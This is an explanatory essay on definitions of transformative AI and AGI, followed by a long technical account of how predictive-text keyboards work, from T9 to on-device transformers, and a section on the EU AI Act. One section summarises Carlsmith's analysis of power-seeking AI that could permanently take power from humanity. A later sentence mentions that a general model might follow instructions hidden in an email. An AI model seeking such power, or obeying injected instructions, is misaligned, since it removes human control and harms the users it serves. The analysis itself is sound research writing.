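Karnofsky thought that anything meeting the detailed definition would quite likely meet the short one, though neither strictly implies the other.

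The existing terms were too restrictive for his purpose. He considered AGI, high-level machine intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most jobs) and superintelligence, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines as an intellect that greatly exceeds people in virtually every domain. A system that fitted any of these would probably be transformative too, because it could do most people's work. But AI with abilities in only a few areas might also cause a revolution. A system that read the scientific literature, proposed hypotheses and designed experiments could speed up technology as much as the industrial revolution did, even if it couldn't do other jobs, such as running a hotel.

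A funder that watched only for human-like AI could miss such cases, and their risks and benefits might differ from those of superintelligence. Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within twenty years at 10% or more, partly because he saw many routes to it under this wider definition, including some that do not reproduce most of what a human brain does.

The 2016 date in the condition about jobs matters because people move to other tasks when machines take over some. Most people once worked on farms, and in rich countries machines now do most of that labour, yet most adults there still have jobs. If the condition referred only to "most jobs", it would always mean the jobs that people still do, and AI could change the economy for decades without meeting it. Fixing the list of tasks at 2016 prevents this economic version of the AI effect.

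The same condition is about what AI could do at a given price, so a system could meet it before any employer had bought it. Karnofsky's short definition is about an effect, but much of his detailed one is about capability and cost.

### Three grades of transformation

Other writers soon adopted the term and changed its meaning. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) compares Karnofsky's definition with three later ones. Allan Dafoe used the term for advanced AI that could lead to "radical changes in welfare, wealth or power". Baobao Zhang and Dafoe used it for systems whose long-term impact may be as profound as that of the industrial revolution. Michael Horowitz defined it by capabilities rather than effects, as AI that can go beyond a narrow task but falls short of superintelligence.

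Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone find all four definitions ambiguous. It is unclear how radical a change in wealth has to be, or how anyone would recognise a change comparable to the industrial revolution. The range from playing a video game to superintelligence includes nearly everything. The White House said in 2018 that AI was already "quickly transforming American life and American business".

"The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence" looks for a common element in historical cases such as electricity, nuclear weapons and the industrial revolution. Each changed the course of human life in a way that is "practically irreversible", meaning that no group could undo the change even if it had the will, the knowledge and the resources. Getting rid of electricity, for example, would probably kill many people, because healthcare and trade depend on it.

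Irreversibility alone would be a low bar. One of their examples of an irreversible change is the QWERTY keyboard, a layout patented in 1878 that many people consider inferior but nobody has replaced. They therefore also consider how large a change is and how many parts of life it affects, and use these to distinguish three grades of change.

| Grade | Change that the AI could cause | Historical comparison | Possible route |
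|---|---|---|---|
| Narrowly transformative | Practically irreversible, but mainly in one domain, such as warfare or education | Nuclear weapons | Wider use of existing surveillance tools or autonomous weapons |
| Transformative | Practically irreversible, and broad enough to affect most important aspects of life | Electricity, the internal combustion engine | Software that people operate in ordinary language; automated decision-making |
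| Radically transformative | Also extreme enough to alter measures of human progress and well-being radically | The agricultural and industrial revolutions | Systems that together can do most economically relevant tasks |

Karnofsky's "transformative AI" belongs in the bottom row, not the middle one, so readers have to check whose scale a writer is using. The bottom row is also the only one that isn't compared to a single historical technology. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone think that clusters of technologies drove the agricultural and industrial revolutions, and suggest that AI might do the same because it is a method that produces many different technologies.

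All three grades depend on a system's potential, since nobody can be sure in advance how a system will affect society. This lets people grade a system before its effects appear, but it makes each grade a forecast. Two people can agree about what a surveillance system does and still grade it differently, because one of them expects courts and voters to restrain it. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone say that whether surveillance irreversibly strengthens authoritarian governments depends more on politics than on technology. Predictive text is easier to grade. It does not reach even the lowest grade, because people could switch it off and lose little.

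### Half of all work, by any mix of machines

*Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) makes the threshold less vague by giving a number. It defines transformative AI as AI that significantly transforms society by replacing people in at least half of economically useful work. The definition covers AGI and explicitly includes narrow systems that reach that threshold.

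A survey at three AI conferences in the summer of 2018 received 164 complete responses. Its questions avoided the term "transformative AI" and referred to "human tasks", meaning all the distinct tasks that people are currently paid to do. Tasks are smaller than jobs, so AI might, for instance, do half of a lawyer's work without replacing the lawyer.

The median respondent thought AI could already do about a fifth of these tasks. In the median forecasts, narrow systems had an even chance of collectively being able to do half of the tasks within ten years and 90% within 25 years. One broadly capable system had an even chance of being able to do 90% within 32.5 years. Respondents therefore tended to expect a collection of narrow systems to reach 90% before a general one, although both medians for 99% of tasks were 50 years.

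These forecasts do not quite match the definition. If AI could do six of a firm's ten tasks, but those six took up only a fifth of the paid hours, it could do 60% of the tasks but only 20% of the work. The survey was also about what would be feasible, whereas the definition requires AI to replace people. An employer may keep its staff for years after a machine could do their tasks.

The idea that narrow systems could do so much owes a lot to the engineer Eric Drexler, who described "comprehensive AI services" in 2019. In this model, developers build many services, each with a limited job, without needing to build one artificial mind that can do everything. They use AI to help develop more services, while people stay involved. To bring a drug to market, one service might search the literature, another propose molecules, another plan the trials and another draft the application to the regulator.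 The service that proposes molecules could not draft the application. With enough such services, though, the collection would do what a general system would do, and might affect employment in much the same way.

AI could therefore be transformative without any single system being general. How far the two properties can be separated depends on what counts as one system. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing an AI system together with its built-in tools. By that standard, a program that passed every request to the right service might well be general.

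A general system differs more clearly from a fixed collection of services when they face new kinds of task. The general system could learn the task, while the collection would fail until somebody built another service. But if the collection included a service that could reliably build new ones, it would adapt too. If generality is defined by learning, it is hard to see why that collection would not be general.

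### Outperforming people at work

Some definitions of AGI use economic terms without requiring an economic effect. OpenAI's charter, published in April 2018, defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that do better than people at "most economically valuable work". In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out that this definition does not specify which tasks qualify or what "most" means. People still dispute whether current models meet it, partly because of that vagueness.

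The charter's definition of AGI doesn't require anyone to use the systems, although the phrase "economically valuable" suggests an effect. It doesn't limit what they cost, either. A system that did an accountant's work better than the accountant, at a thousand times the cost, would count towards AGI under the charter but change almost nothing in accountancy. Karnofsky's condition about jobs excludes such a system because it costs too much.

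Surveys of AI researchers usually refer to high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), but they have defined it in two different ways. In a survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, it meant AI that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. In later surveys led by Katja Grace, it meant unaided machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The second standard is much higher, so the two sets of forecast dates for HLMI are not directly comparable.

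The wording of a question can shift forecasts by decades, even within one survey. In the 2016 survey by Grace and colleagues, the median forecast for an even chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) was 45 years, but the median for AI outperforming people at all jobs was 120 years. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe the two questions as logically equivalent. In the 2023 survey, the corresponding medians were 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

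Sarma and colleagues suggest that the second date is later because full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability. If the questions really are equivalent, deployment cannot be part of what the second one means, since machines that can do every task can also do every job made up of those tasks. It may still explain the answers, because a question about jobs could lead people to think of employers, unions and customers, and to forecast what will happen instead of what machines will be able to do. A survey meant to measure expectations about capability may then be measuring expectations about effects.

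### The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

For several years, a definition of AGI also had legal consequences. When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) describes the clause behind this phrase, under which Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved AGI. The clause gave OpenAI a reason to conclude early that it had achieved AGI, and Microsoft a reason to disagree. The phrase "most economically valuable work" in OpenAI's charter was too vague to settle such a dispute.

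In December 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed on a financial test for AGI in 2023. OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had developed systems with the "ability to generate" the maximum total profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. According to The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*, the agreement combined this test with a version of the definition in OpenAI's charter, which requires systems to outperform people at most commercially valuable work. OpenAI was losing money at the time and did not expect an annual profit until 2029.

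A profit test is attractive because accountants can check it. The Daily Star's *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* compares it with catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose money if a disaster strikes. These bonds increasingly use triggers that are easy to observe, such as the wind speed at a particular place. Similarly, when companies buy the makers of experimental drugs, part of the payment often depends on whether the US regulator approves the drug by a certain date.

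Profit is a poor measure of AGI, however. A company could earn $100 billion from a narrow product, and a general system that its developer gave away would earn nothing. The reported wording also referred to the ability to generate profits, so the companies could still have disagreed about whether a system that had not yet earned them qualified.

In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft changed their agreement to require an independent panel of experts to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had achieved AGI. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first. In February 2026, the companies said that the contractual definition of AGI had not changed.

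Two months later, the companies appear to have dropped the AGI clause. On April 27, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft would keep a licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but it would no longer be exclusive. Willison takes the words about technology progress to mean that the AGI clause no longer applies. The rights and payments now run to fixed dates, so the companies have much less to argue about.

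### Carlsmith's narrower target

Effect definitions are of little use to someone who wants to predict the effect. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, set out to estimate the chance that AI systems would permanently take power away from humanity. Such systems would certainly be transformative in Karnofsky's sense. But Carlsmith objects that the transformation is "the result, not the cause". To forecast it without arguing in a circle, one has to describe the systems that might bring it about. He focuses on systems with three properties:

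- Advanced capability: the system outperforms the best people at some set of tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, military strategy, hacking or persuasion.
- Agentic planning: it makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, on the basis of a model of the world.
- Strategic awareness: its model is good enough to represent, with reasonable accuracy, what would follow from gaining or keeping power over people and the real world.

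A thermostat does not plan. AlphaGo does, but its model of the world covers only the Go board. Writing an excellent business plan on request is not enough for a language model to qualify, because it is not using the plan to choose its own actions. In 2021 Carlsmith thought existing AI systems lacked planning, strategic awareness or both. Today's strongest agents make and carry out long plans, so they come much closer to his description, while a phone keyboard has none of the three properties.

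Carlsmith's definition is narrower than Karnofsky's because it excludes AI that changes the world without planning anything, such as a very effective surveillance tool. A system does not need to be general to qualify, since it could excel at only a few powerful tasks. It could also consist of many smaller systems, none of which plans by itself, so a combination of Drexler's services could qualify if the combination made plans.

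Carlsmith does not make AGI his threshold, because he thinks AI could threaten humanity without meeting such a strong condition. He also objects that the usual contrast between AGI and narrow AI makes it too easy to confuse the ability to learn tasks with the ability to perform them. A bright new employee could learn almost any job in an office but cannot yet do most of them, while a program trained separately on each of those jobs might do them all and be unable to learn another. People could reasonably call either one general. A system's current skills matter most if the worry is about what it could do this week, but its ability to learn may matter more over several years.

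Carlsmith admits that his standard is imprecise, because the skills that bring power change as society and technology change. A capability definition can therefore depend on the outside world too. He also deliberately includes some systems that might be too weak to threaten anyone, and he doubts that any capability threshold is both necessary and sufficient for danger.

### How much distribution does an effect need?

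A single machine in one building can satisfy a capability definition. Sarma and colleagues distinguish when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it, from when people use it widely and when it measurably affects productivity, jobs or security. In their example, a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 could both be right.

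A technology's effects can come long after its adoption. In American manufacturing, large productivity gains came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. Sarma and colleagues think AI may not take as long, because software can spread almost instantly and capable AI might help with its own deployment. ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch, which is evidence of fast adoption but not of a change on the scale of the industrial revolution.

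A forecast can depend mostly on whether the definition requires AI to be widely used. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) wrote *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* for an Open Philanthropy contest that defined AGI as AI that can quickly and affordably be trained to do nearly all valuable tasks at roughly human cost or less. They took this to mean that the systems must already be working at scale by 2043, at no more than $25 an hour. By this standard, a machine that was as intelligent as a person, advised governments and wrote bestselling books would not count if it cost too much to run.

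Allyn-Feuer and Sanders reached their 2023 estimate of 0.4% by multiplying the probabilities of ten steps. They gave a 60% chance that people would invent the necessary algorithms and, if so, a 40% chance of finding a way for the systems to learn faster than people, which together make 24%. The other eight steps, which include cheap computing, cheap robots, enough chips and electricity, and no derailment by regulation or war, reduce this to 0.4%. Even if every number is wrong, the steps show how much depends on things other than the machine's intelligence. Some of that dependence comes from how Allyn-Feuer and Sanders read the rules, since AI that "can" be trained cheaply might exist before anyone has deployed it.

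A definition based on effects therefore usually requires something to be widespread, but that may be the consequences more than the AI itself. Nuclear weapons changed relations between all countries, although only a few have owned them. A research system in a single data centre could invent a technology that spread around the world, and so meet Karnofsky's condition about science even if it ran only there. A government could put face-reading cameras on every street and change how everyone behaves in public, even if only the police used the system.

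## How does predictive text work, and is it advanced AI?

Predictive text is one of the most widespread uses of AI. Google's Gboard, one of several popular phone keyboards, had over a billion installs by 2019. Engineers have replaced the method behind the suggestions several times, though the row above the keys looks much the same from year to year. Some of the newest writing tools on phones run on general-purpose models, so whether predictive text counts as advanced AI could depend on the keyboard, and even on which button the user presses.

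### Looking words up in a dictionary

On mobile phones of the late 1990s, most number keys had three or four letters. To type an "o", the third letter on the 6 key, people pressed 6 three times. "Good" took eight presses, plus a pause between the two o's. T9, which the Seattle company Tegic released in 1997, cut this to four presses, one per letter.

The keys for "good" are 4, 6, 6 and 3. Each carries three letters, so the sequence could stand for 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 strings, most of them nonsense like "inme". T9 looked the sequence up in a built-in dictionary and kept only the real words, including "good", "home", "gone" and "hood". It ordered them by frequency, so the user saw the most common word first and could move on to the others.

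A phone can predict words without learning anything, by using a stored list of how often each word occurs in ordinary text. This method ignores the rest of the sentence. If "good" is more common than "home", the phone offers "good" even after "call me when you get", where almost nobody wants it.

### Counting which words follow which

Counting pairs of words helps with this. Suppose that "see" occurs 200 times in a collection of text messages, and that the next word is "you" 90 times. The estimated probability of "you" after "see" is then:

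P(you | see) = 90 ÷ 200 = 0.45

With counts like these, a keyboard can suggest a word before the user presses a key. It can also interpret sloppy typing more accurately. When a thumb lands between two letters, the software combines how close each letter was with how likely each resulting word is. Even a table of word pairs is a language model, though a very crude one, because it assigns probabilities to the next word.

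Word pairs that never occur in the collection cause problems. If nobody in the collection wrote "see otters", the estimate is 0 ÷ 200 = 0, and the keyboard treats the phrase as impossible. It might then "correct" "otters" to "others", even if the person typed it carefully.

Engineers deal with this by smoothing, which reserves some probability for unseen pairs. The simplest version adds 1 to every count. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, the probability of "you" would then be 91 ÷ 10,200, or about 0.009. This works badly because the best guess loses nearly all its probability to thousands of words that rarely follow "see".

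A better version subtracts a little from the count of each pair that occurred. Suppose 40 different words followed "see" and the method subtracts 0.5 from each of their counts. The probability of "you" falls only to 89.5 ÷ 200, or about 0.448. The subtractions free up 20 ÷ 200, or 0.10, for all the words that never followed "see", and the method divides this tenth according to how common each word is in general. "Otters" now gets a tiny probability instead of zero. Engineers call this backing off, because the model uses counts for single words when it has no count for a pair.

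The same idea works with longer sequences. *Federated learning for mobile keyboard prediction* (Hard, Rao and colleagues, 2018) describes the model that Gboard had been using for English. It stored 1.25 million sequences of one to five words, looked for the longest one that matched what the user had just typed, and also considered shorter matches.

The model knew 164,000 single words, which can form almost 27 billion pairs. Even if all its longer entries had been pairs, they would have covered only about one possible pair in 25,000. Counts also don't carry over from one word to another, so however often people write "see you on Tuesday", the counts for "see you on Wednesday" stay the same. *Privacy-Preserving Transformers* (Abouelenin, Abdelrehim and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft paper about its SwiftKey keyboard, reports that counting worked very well for short contexts but poorly for longer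 sequences and for anything absent from the training data.

A keyboard can't solve this by storing far more data. According to Hard and colleagues, users expect a response within about 20 milliseconds, and a model that used the processor too heavily would soon drain the battery. Keyboard models therefore rarely exceeded tens of megabytes.

### Small neural networks

Hard and colleagues tried a small neural network instead of counts. The network represents each of 10,000 words as a list of 96 numbers. Training adjusts these lists, and words that people use in similar ways tend to end up with similar lists. "Tuesday" and "Wednesday" have similar lists, for example, so much of what the network learns about one applies to the other.

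The network processes a sentence one word at a time and keeps a running summary of it in 670 units. Numbers between 0 and 1, called gates, determine how much of its old content a unit keeps after each new word. In this design, a single gate sets both how much old content a unit keeps and how much new content it takes in, so a unit that keeps 0.7 of the old takes in 0.3 of the new. Using one gate instead of two reduces the number of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) in this part of the network by a quarter.

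At the end, the model computes a score for every word in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Softmax raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of the results. If the vocabulary had only three words, with scores of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities would be about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

The network has 1.4 million parameters and takes up 1.4 megabytes. More than two thirds of the parameters are in the lists that represent words.

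To learn how people type, a network needs examples of typing, and those are private. Public text is a poor substitute, since people don't text the way they write web pages. Google's answer was federated learning, which repeats four steps:

1. A server sends the current network to a few hundred phones.
2. Each phone adjusts the network to fit text that its owner has typed.
3. The phones send back the adjusted parameters but not the text.
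4. The server averages the parameters, giving more weight to phones with more text, and starts again.

Suppose one phone has 300 sentences and computes a value of 0.10 for some parameter, while another has 100 sentences and computes 0.50. The new value is 0.75 × 0.10 + 0.25 × 0.50 = 0.20. In the actual study, the process took 3,000 rounds over four or five days and used 600 million sentences from 1.5 million phones. Phones took part only while they were idle, charging and on an unmetered connection. *Federated Learning of N-gram Language Models* (2019) applies the same method to models based on counts, so it isn't limited to neural networks.

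On text stored on users' phones, the federated network's first suggestion was correct 15.8% of the time, compared with 12.5% for the old model. An identical network that Google trained on its own servers, using text from people who had agreed to share it, reached 15.0%. In live use, people tapped only 2.35% of the federated network's suggestions and 2.13% of the old model's, a relative gain of about 10%. This is a real improvement, especially since the old model had a far larger vocabulary and could draw on each user's history and contacts.

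Google kept the design for years. When researchers extracted the model from the app for *Two Models are Better than One* (2022), it still had 670 units and a dictionary of about 9,500 words. Training on phones also limited how large the models could be. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a replacement for this training method that Google now uses for Gboard. Phones upload encrypted text, and only approved programs running in secure areas of Google's servers can decrypt it. Most of the computing happens on the servers, so a phone's limited power no longer restricts training in the same way, though the finished model may still have to fit on the phone.

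### Transformers on the phone

According to AppleInsider, Apple announced in 2023 that the iPhone keyboard in iOS 17 would use a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's chatbots. A recurrent network like Gboard's has to compress all the earlier text into one running summary, whereas a transformer can use each earlier word directly and give more weight to the relevant ones. For example, after "the keys that I left on the kitchen table", a transformer can use "keys" to rank "are" above "is", even though "table" is much closer.

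*A look at Apple's new Transformer-powered predictive text model* (2023), by Jack Cook, examines the same feature in a test version of Apple's Mac software. Cook inferred from the model's files that it had about 34 million parameters and a design like that of GPT-2, the language model OpenAI released in 2019. This would make it about 24 times the size of the Gboard network but less than a third the size of the smallest GPT-2. Its vocabulary of 15,000 tokens (words or word fragments) included 100 emojis.

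In normal use, the feature mostly completed single words. Cook also wrote a script that started with "Today" and repeatedly accepted the top suggestion. The rambling result began "Today is the day of the day and the day of the week". Each word plausibly follows the last few, but the sentence as a whole makes little sense. Apple needed a model that was fast, used little battery power and was usually right about the next word or two, rather than one that could write paragraphs.

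A transformer also improved SwiftKey's predictions only slightly on short samples of real typing. Abouelenin and colleagues built a transformer of about 6 megabytes and compared it with the recurrent network already in the product. The transformer predicted 17.34% of next words correctly and the existing network 16.20%, but the transformer had a vocabulary of 20,000 words and the existing network only 10,000. A recurrent network with 20,000 words scored 17.32%, so the larger vocabulary seems to account for almost all of the gain.

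In a two-week trial with real users, the transformer made little difference to how accurately people typed. Abouelenin and colleagues explain that SwiftKey also learns from each person's own typing, which eventually matters more than the model it came with. Newer users benefited somewhat. There may be a limit to how well any software can guess the next word of a stranger's message.

By 2026, phones also had writing tools that did much more than suggest the next word. In June, Apple (2026) announced software that suggests spelling and grammar changes as people type in any app, and suggests replies to emails and messages in the user's own style. It came out on September 14. These tools run on a family of models that Apple built with Google. The smallest has 3 billion parameters, nearly 90 times Cook's estimate for the 2023 keyboard. A larger one, with 20 billion, can also run on the most capable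 devices. iPhones older than the iPhone 15 Pro do not support these tools. Apple did not say what now runs the plain row of suggested words, which could still be a much smaller model.

### What a keyboard shares with a chatbot

Predictive text and chatbots both use a program that takes some text and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Their basic training is also similar. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* gives the example "The professor gave the student a lower grade than he…", where "deserved" should be much more probable than "grapes". During training, the model produces its probabilities, and an algorithm then adjusts the parameters to make the word that actually came next more probable. To write a whole answer, a chatbot adds a token to the text, calculates new probabilities and repeats. Cook's script did the same with the Mac keyboard.

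The most obvious difference is scale. Even Apple's 3-billion-parameter model, which is small by chatbot standards, is over 2,000 times as large as the Gboard network. Chatbots also work with far more text at once. The messages Google used for server training averaged about four words, whereas a chatbot can consider a whole contract when answering a question about one clause.

The two also differ in their later training. *The Surprising Power of Next Word Prediction*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that learning to predict the next word is only the first of several steps in making a system like ChatGPT. Apple followed this step with examples of good responses and with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to how well its outputs score. A keyboard can also have a second stage, as with SwiftKey's transformer, which trained first on web pages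 and tweets, then on what users typed. But both stages trained it to predict the next word, whereas a chatbot's later training is meant to make it helpful, accurate or good at solving problems.

A keyboard's suggestion does nothing until someone taps it, but developers can connect a chatbot's output to other programs. If the model produces a command in an agreed format, such as one to search the web or run code, the surrounding software carries it out and adds the result to the text. The model then continues from the new text and may produce another command. An agent repeats this loop, sometimes for hours. The model still outputs only tokens at each step, but the software can change files and send emails as a result.

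### "Glorified autocomplete"

Sceptics often call chatbots glorified autocomplete. They argue that a chatbot, like a keyboard, only predicts the next word, that a keyboard plainly doesn't understand or reason, and that making it bigger doesn't change what it is. *Autocomplete in Overdrive*, a lesson in The Bullshit Machines' online course, makes a careful version of this argument. It describes language models as predictive text generators and calls the range of complex tasks they can do remarkable, but warns against concluding from this that they understand human experience or can reason logically.

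The argument describes the mechanism correctly, but its inference from how a model produces text to what computation can lie behind that text is weak. For example, given "17 × 24 =", a model based on counts that has never stored this sequence backs off to a shorter one, and may predict whatever number most often follows an equals sign. A model that has learned to multiply also predicts the next token, but it gives a high probability to 408.

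*Aren't AIs just predicting the next token?*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes a similar point using the transcript of an interview between a physics student and a professor. The task is to predict the professor's answer to a question. Guessing that the professor will say "well" takes no physics, but reliably predicting the rest of the answer seems to require some. The example supports the view that better prediction requires knowledge of the world, but testing is needed to find out how much of that knowledge a particular model has acquired.

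Another reply separates the process that shaped a system from what the system does now. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* compares language models with people. Evolution shaped human brains for reproduction, yet a monk can choose celibacy. Brains also learn partly by predicting what they will see and hear next. A child may learn addition because that is the only way to predict how a teacher will finish "three plus three is", but we don't conclude that the child is merely predicting sounds. The comparison doesn't prove that language models think as people do, but it does show that being trained to predict doesn't rule this out.

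Later training with reinforcement learning weakens the argument further, because the model's probabilities are then no longer simply estimates of what a human writer would put next. A model rewarded for correct solutions can give a high probability to a step that appears nowhere in its training data, because similar steps have led to correct answers. This makes the word "predict" a little misleading, even though the model still produces one token at a time.

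The sceptics are right that fluency is poor evidence of good reasoning, because a model can produce a confident, well-written answer that is wrong. None of these replies settles the philosophical dispute about understanding, but capability definitions don't depend on it. Morris and colleagues' first principle for defining AGI is to look at what a system can do, not how it does it. If a system can do an accountant's work, whether it "really" thinks matters little to the accountant. The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* complains that critics treat remarks about the meaning of words as rebuttals of claims that AI will transform the world.

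Keyboards and chatbots can use the same method without having the same abilities or limits, so each has to be judged on what it can do. Even if chatbots are advanced AI, the shared method doesn't mean that billions of people have been using advanced AI for years through their keyboards.

### What the keyboard can do, by each definition

Morris and colleagues' table of example systems omits predictive text but includes a similar tool, spelling and grammar checkers such as Grammarly. The table rates these as "Expert Narrow AI", at Level 3 (the 90th percentile of skilled adults), and rates ChatGPT, as it was in September 2023, at Level 1 in the general column. The grammar checker therefore ranks two levels above the chatbot, although few people would call it more advanced. A level is only informative alongside its column, narrow or general. The same chatbot can appear in both, since the table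 also lists leading language models as "Competent" narrow AI for some tasks, such as writing short essays.

The four generations of predictive text might fall at different levels. T9 resembles the simple rule-based systems that Morris and colleagues put at Level 1, or perhaps the calculator software at Level 0, "No AI". Placing a neural keyboard would require comparing it with skilled adults guessing the next word in strangers' messages. Being right 16% of the time doesn't sound expert, but people might not do much better. All four generations would stay in the narrow column whatever the result. Their popularity wouldn't change their placement either, because Morris and colleagues deliberately leave deployment out of their definition.

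On Legg and Hutter's measure of universal intelligence, a keyboard that learns from its user might well outscore Deep Blue if somebody connected the keyboard's suggestions to actions, for the same reason that their basic table-keeping program would. This strange result comes more from the formula than from anything keyboards can do.

The other capability definitions give clearer answers.

| Definition | How an ordinary predictive keyboard does |
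|---|---|
| Chollet: skill-acquisition efficiency | Poorly. Gboard's network needed 600 million sentences to learn one task, although keyboards can pick up a user's new words quickly |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel: grades of generality | G.1, or G.2 if correcting, completing and predicting words count as separate tasks |
| Hendrycks and colleagues: ten-domain score | A few marks for language at most, and almost nothing elsewhere |
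| Burnell and colleagues: cognitive profile | Some ability to generate text, but far below the median adult overall |
| Legg: minimal AGI | Fails, because it cannot do most of the cognitive tasks that people typically can |
| *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* | Fails, because it cannot learn important tasks outside typing |
| OpenAI's charter | Fails, because it is not autonomous and cannot do most valuable work |

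The keyboard also ranks low among current models, although the kind of design Cook found in Apple's was once near the top. In 2019 OpenAI at first held back the largest version of GPT-2 because it feared misuse. Four years later, Apple was apparently using a smaller model of the same general design to finish people's words.

### Would a minute a day be transformative?

Predictive text seems more likely to count as advanced AI under definitions based on effects, since a small benefit to billions of people could add up. As a rough calculation with invented figures, if predictive text saves 4 billion people one minute a day each, it saves about 67 million hours a day, equal to the working day of more than 8 million people. If 3.5 billion people work eight hours a day, they work 28 billion hours in total, so the saving is roughly 0.24% of all hours worked.

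Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee set a threshold of half of all economically useful work. Predictive text would have to save each of its 4 billion users three and a half hours a day to reach it, and most people probably don't spend that long typing on their phones.

Even 0.24% is a high estimate of the working time saved. Chat and social media apps accounted for 82% of the phone text in the study by Hard and colleagues, so people would save much of that time in their private lives. This is still useful, but it doesn't replace anyone's labour.

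Karnofsky's comparison with the industrial revolution is an even stricter standard. If the world economy grows by about 3% a year, a one-off gain of 0.24% equals only about a month of growth.

Predictive text could have effects besides saving time. For example, if billions of people accept similar suggestions, their messages may become more alike. This would be worth studying, but the effect would have to be very large to be comparable to the spread of farming or factories.

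Economists' idea of a general-purpose technology, such as electricity, helps explain why wide use isn't enough. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel note that such a technology must keep improving, spread throughout the economy and lead to complementary inventions. Predictive text has improved and spread very widely, but few inventions depend on it. The main exception may be federated learning, a training method whose early uses included next-word prediction. Daly and colleagues report that other groups have since used it to train models on hospital records and to detect fraud at banks. But those are uses of the training method, which a hospital can adopt without using predictive text.

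### When a narrow button runs a general model

So far, the keyboard's model has been about as narrow as the keyboard, but many writing tools now use broader models. For example, a recent iPhone can suggest a reply to an email using a family of models that Apple also uses to correct grammar, edit pictures and run its assistant, Siri. The thing to classify could be the narrow feature, the broader models behind it, or the phone, which contains both.

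There is a good argument for classifying the feature rather than the underlying model, because the feature determines what the user can do. If a system's built-in tools count in its favour, as Burnell and colleagues propose, then the restrictions its developer builds in should count against it. A simple test is whether the user can get the feature to do anything beyond its stated purpose. A "rewrite" box that will also draft a contract or explain a medical term on request is a chatbot. One that only returns the user's sentence with the spelling corrected is a narrow system, however capable the model.

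The restrictions can be weak, though. Apple's *What's new in iOS 27* says apps can use its on-device model or cloud models such as Claude and Gemini, and can change models, tools and instructions while running. A developer could therefore quickly switch the same button to a much stronger model. General models can also fail in ways that simpler software can't. For example, a general model might follow instructions hidden in an email, which a table of word counts could never do. Judging what could go wrong with a feature therefore requires looking at the model behind it as well as what the button does.

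Two features can run on the same model but use quite different amounts of it. Apple's 20-billion-parameter model activates only 1 to 4 billion parameters at a time, and Apple sets the number in advance for each use, with 1 billion for dictation.

Classifying the whole product would cause a different problem, because we would learn what somebody could do with the phone but not what they did. Apple's new Siri can answer questions on almost any topic and take actions in apps, so the phone includes a fairly general system. But a person who never opens Siri and only accepts spelling corrections hasn't really used that system. We can tell what they did only from the feature they used.

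A narrow feature can also do something significant. After one tap, Apple's Passwords app can visit websites and replace a user's weak passwords without further instructions. The feature only manages passwords, so it is about as narrow as a keyboard, but it acts on the user's accounts, and a mistake could lock someone out of their bank. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's separate scales for generality and autonomy show this difference, which a single scale from "embedded tool" to "advanced AI" would hide.

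Whether to classify features, products or models therefore depends on the question. Features are the best choice for finding out what kind of AI people use, products for what they could use, and models for assessing hidden risks or what a developer could offer next. Regulators face the same choice, and the EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models and for the systems that companies build with them.

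## Where do laws and official rules draw the line?

The EU's AI Act applies to software only if it meets the Act's definition of an "AI system". American officials and lawmakers have drawn other lines for purposes such as buying software for government offices, regulating the largest models and banning machines that could match human abilities. A phone keyboard counts as AI under some of these rules but not others.

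### The seven-part definition in the EU

The Act's definition has applied since February 2025. In its *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), the European Commission divides it into seven parts. An AI system:

1. runs on machines;
2. has some independence from people by design;
3. may go on learning after its release;
4. has objectives, whether or not anyone has stated them;
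5. infers from its input how to generate outputs;
6. produces outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions;
7. can influence a physical or virtual environment through those outputs.

Most of these parts exclude very little. The word "may" makes later learning optional. A program has enough independence if it can turn a person's input into an output that nobody specified exactly, so software that waits for every command can still qualify. Almost any program influences at least a virtual environment.

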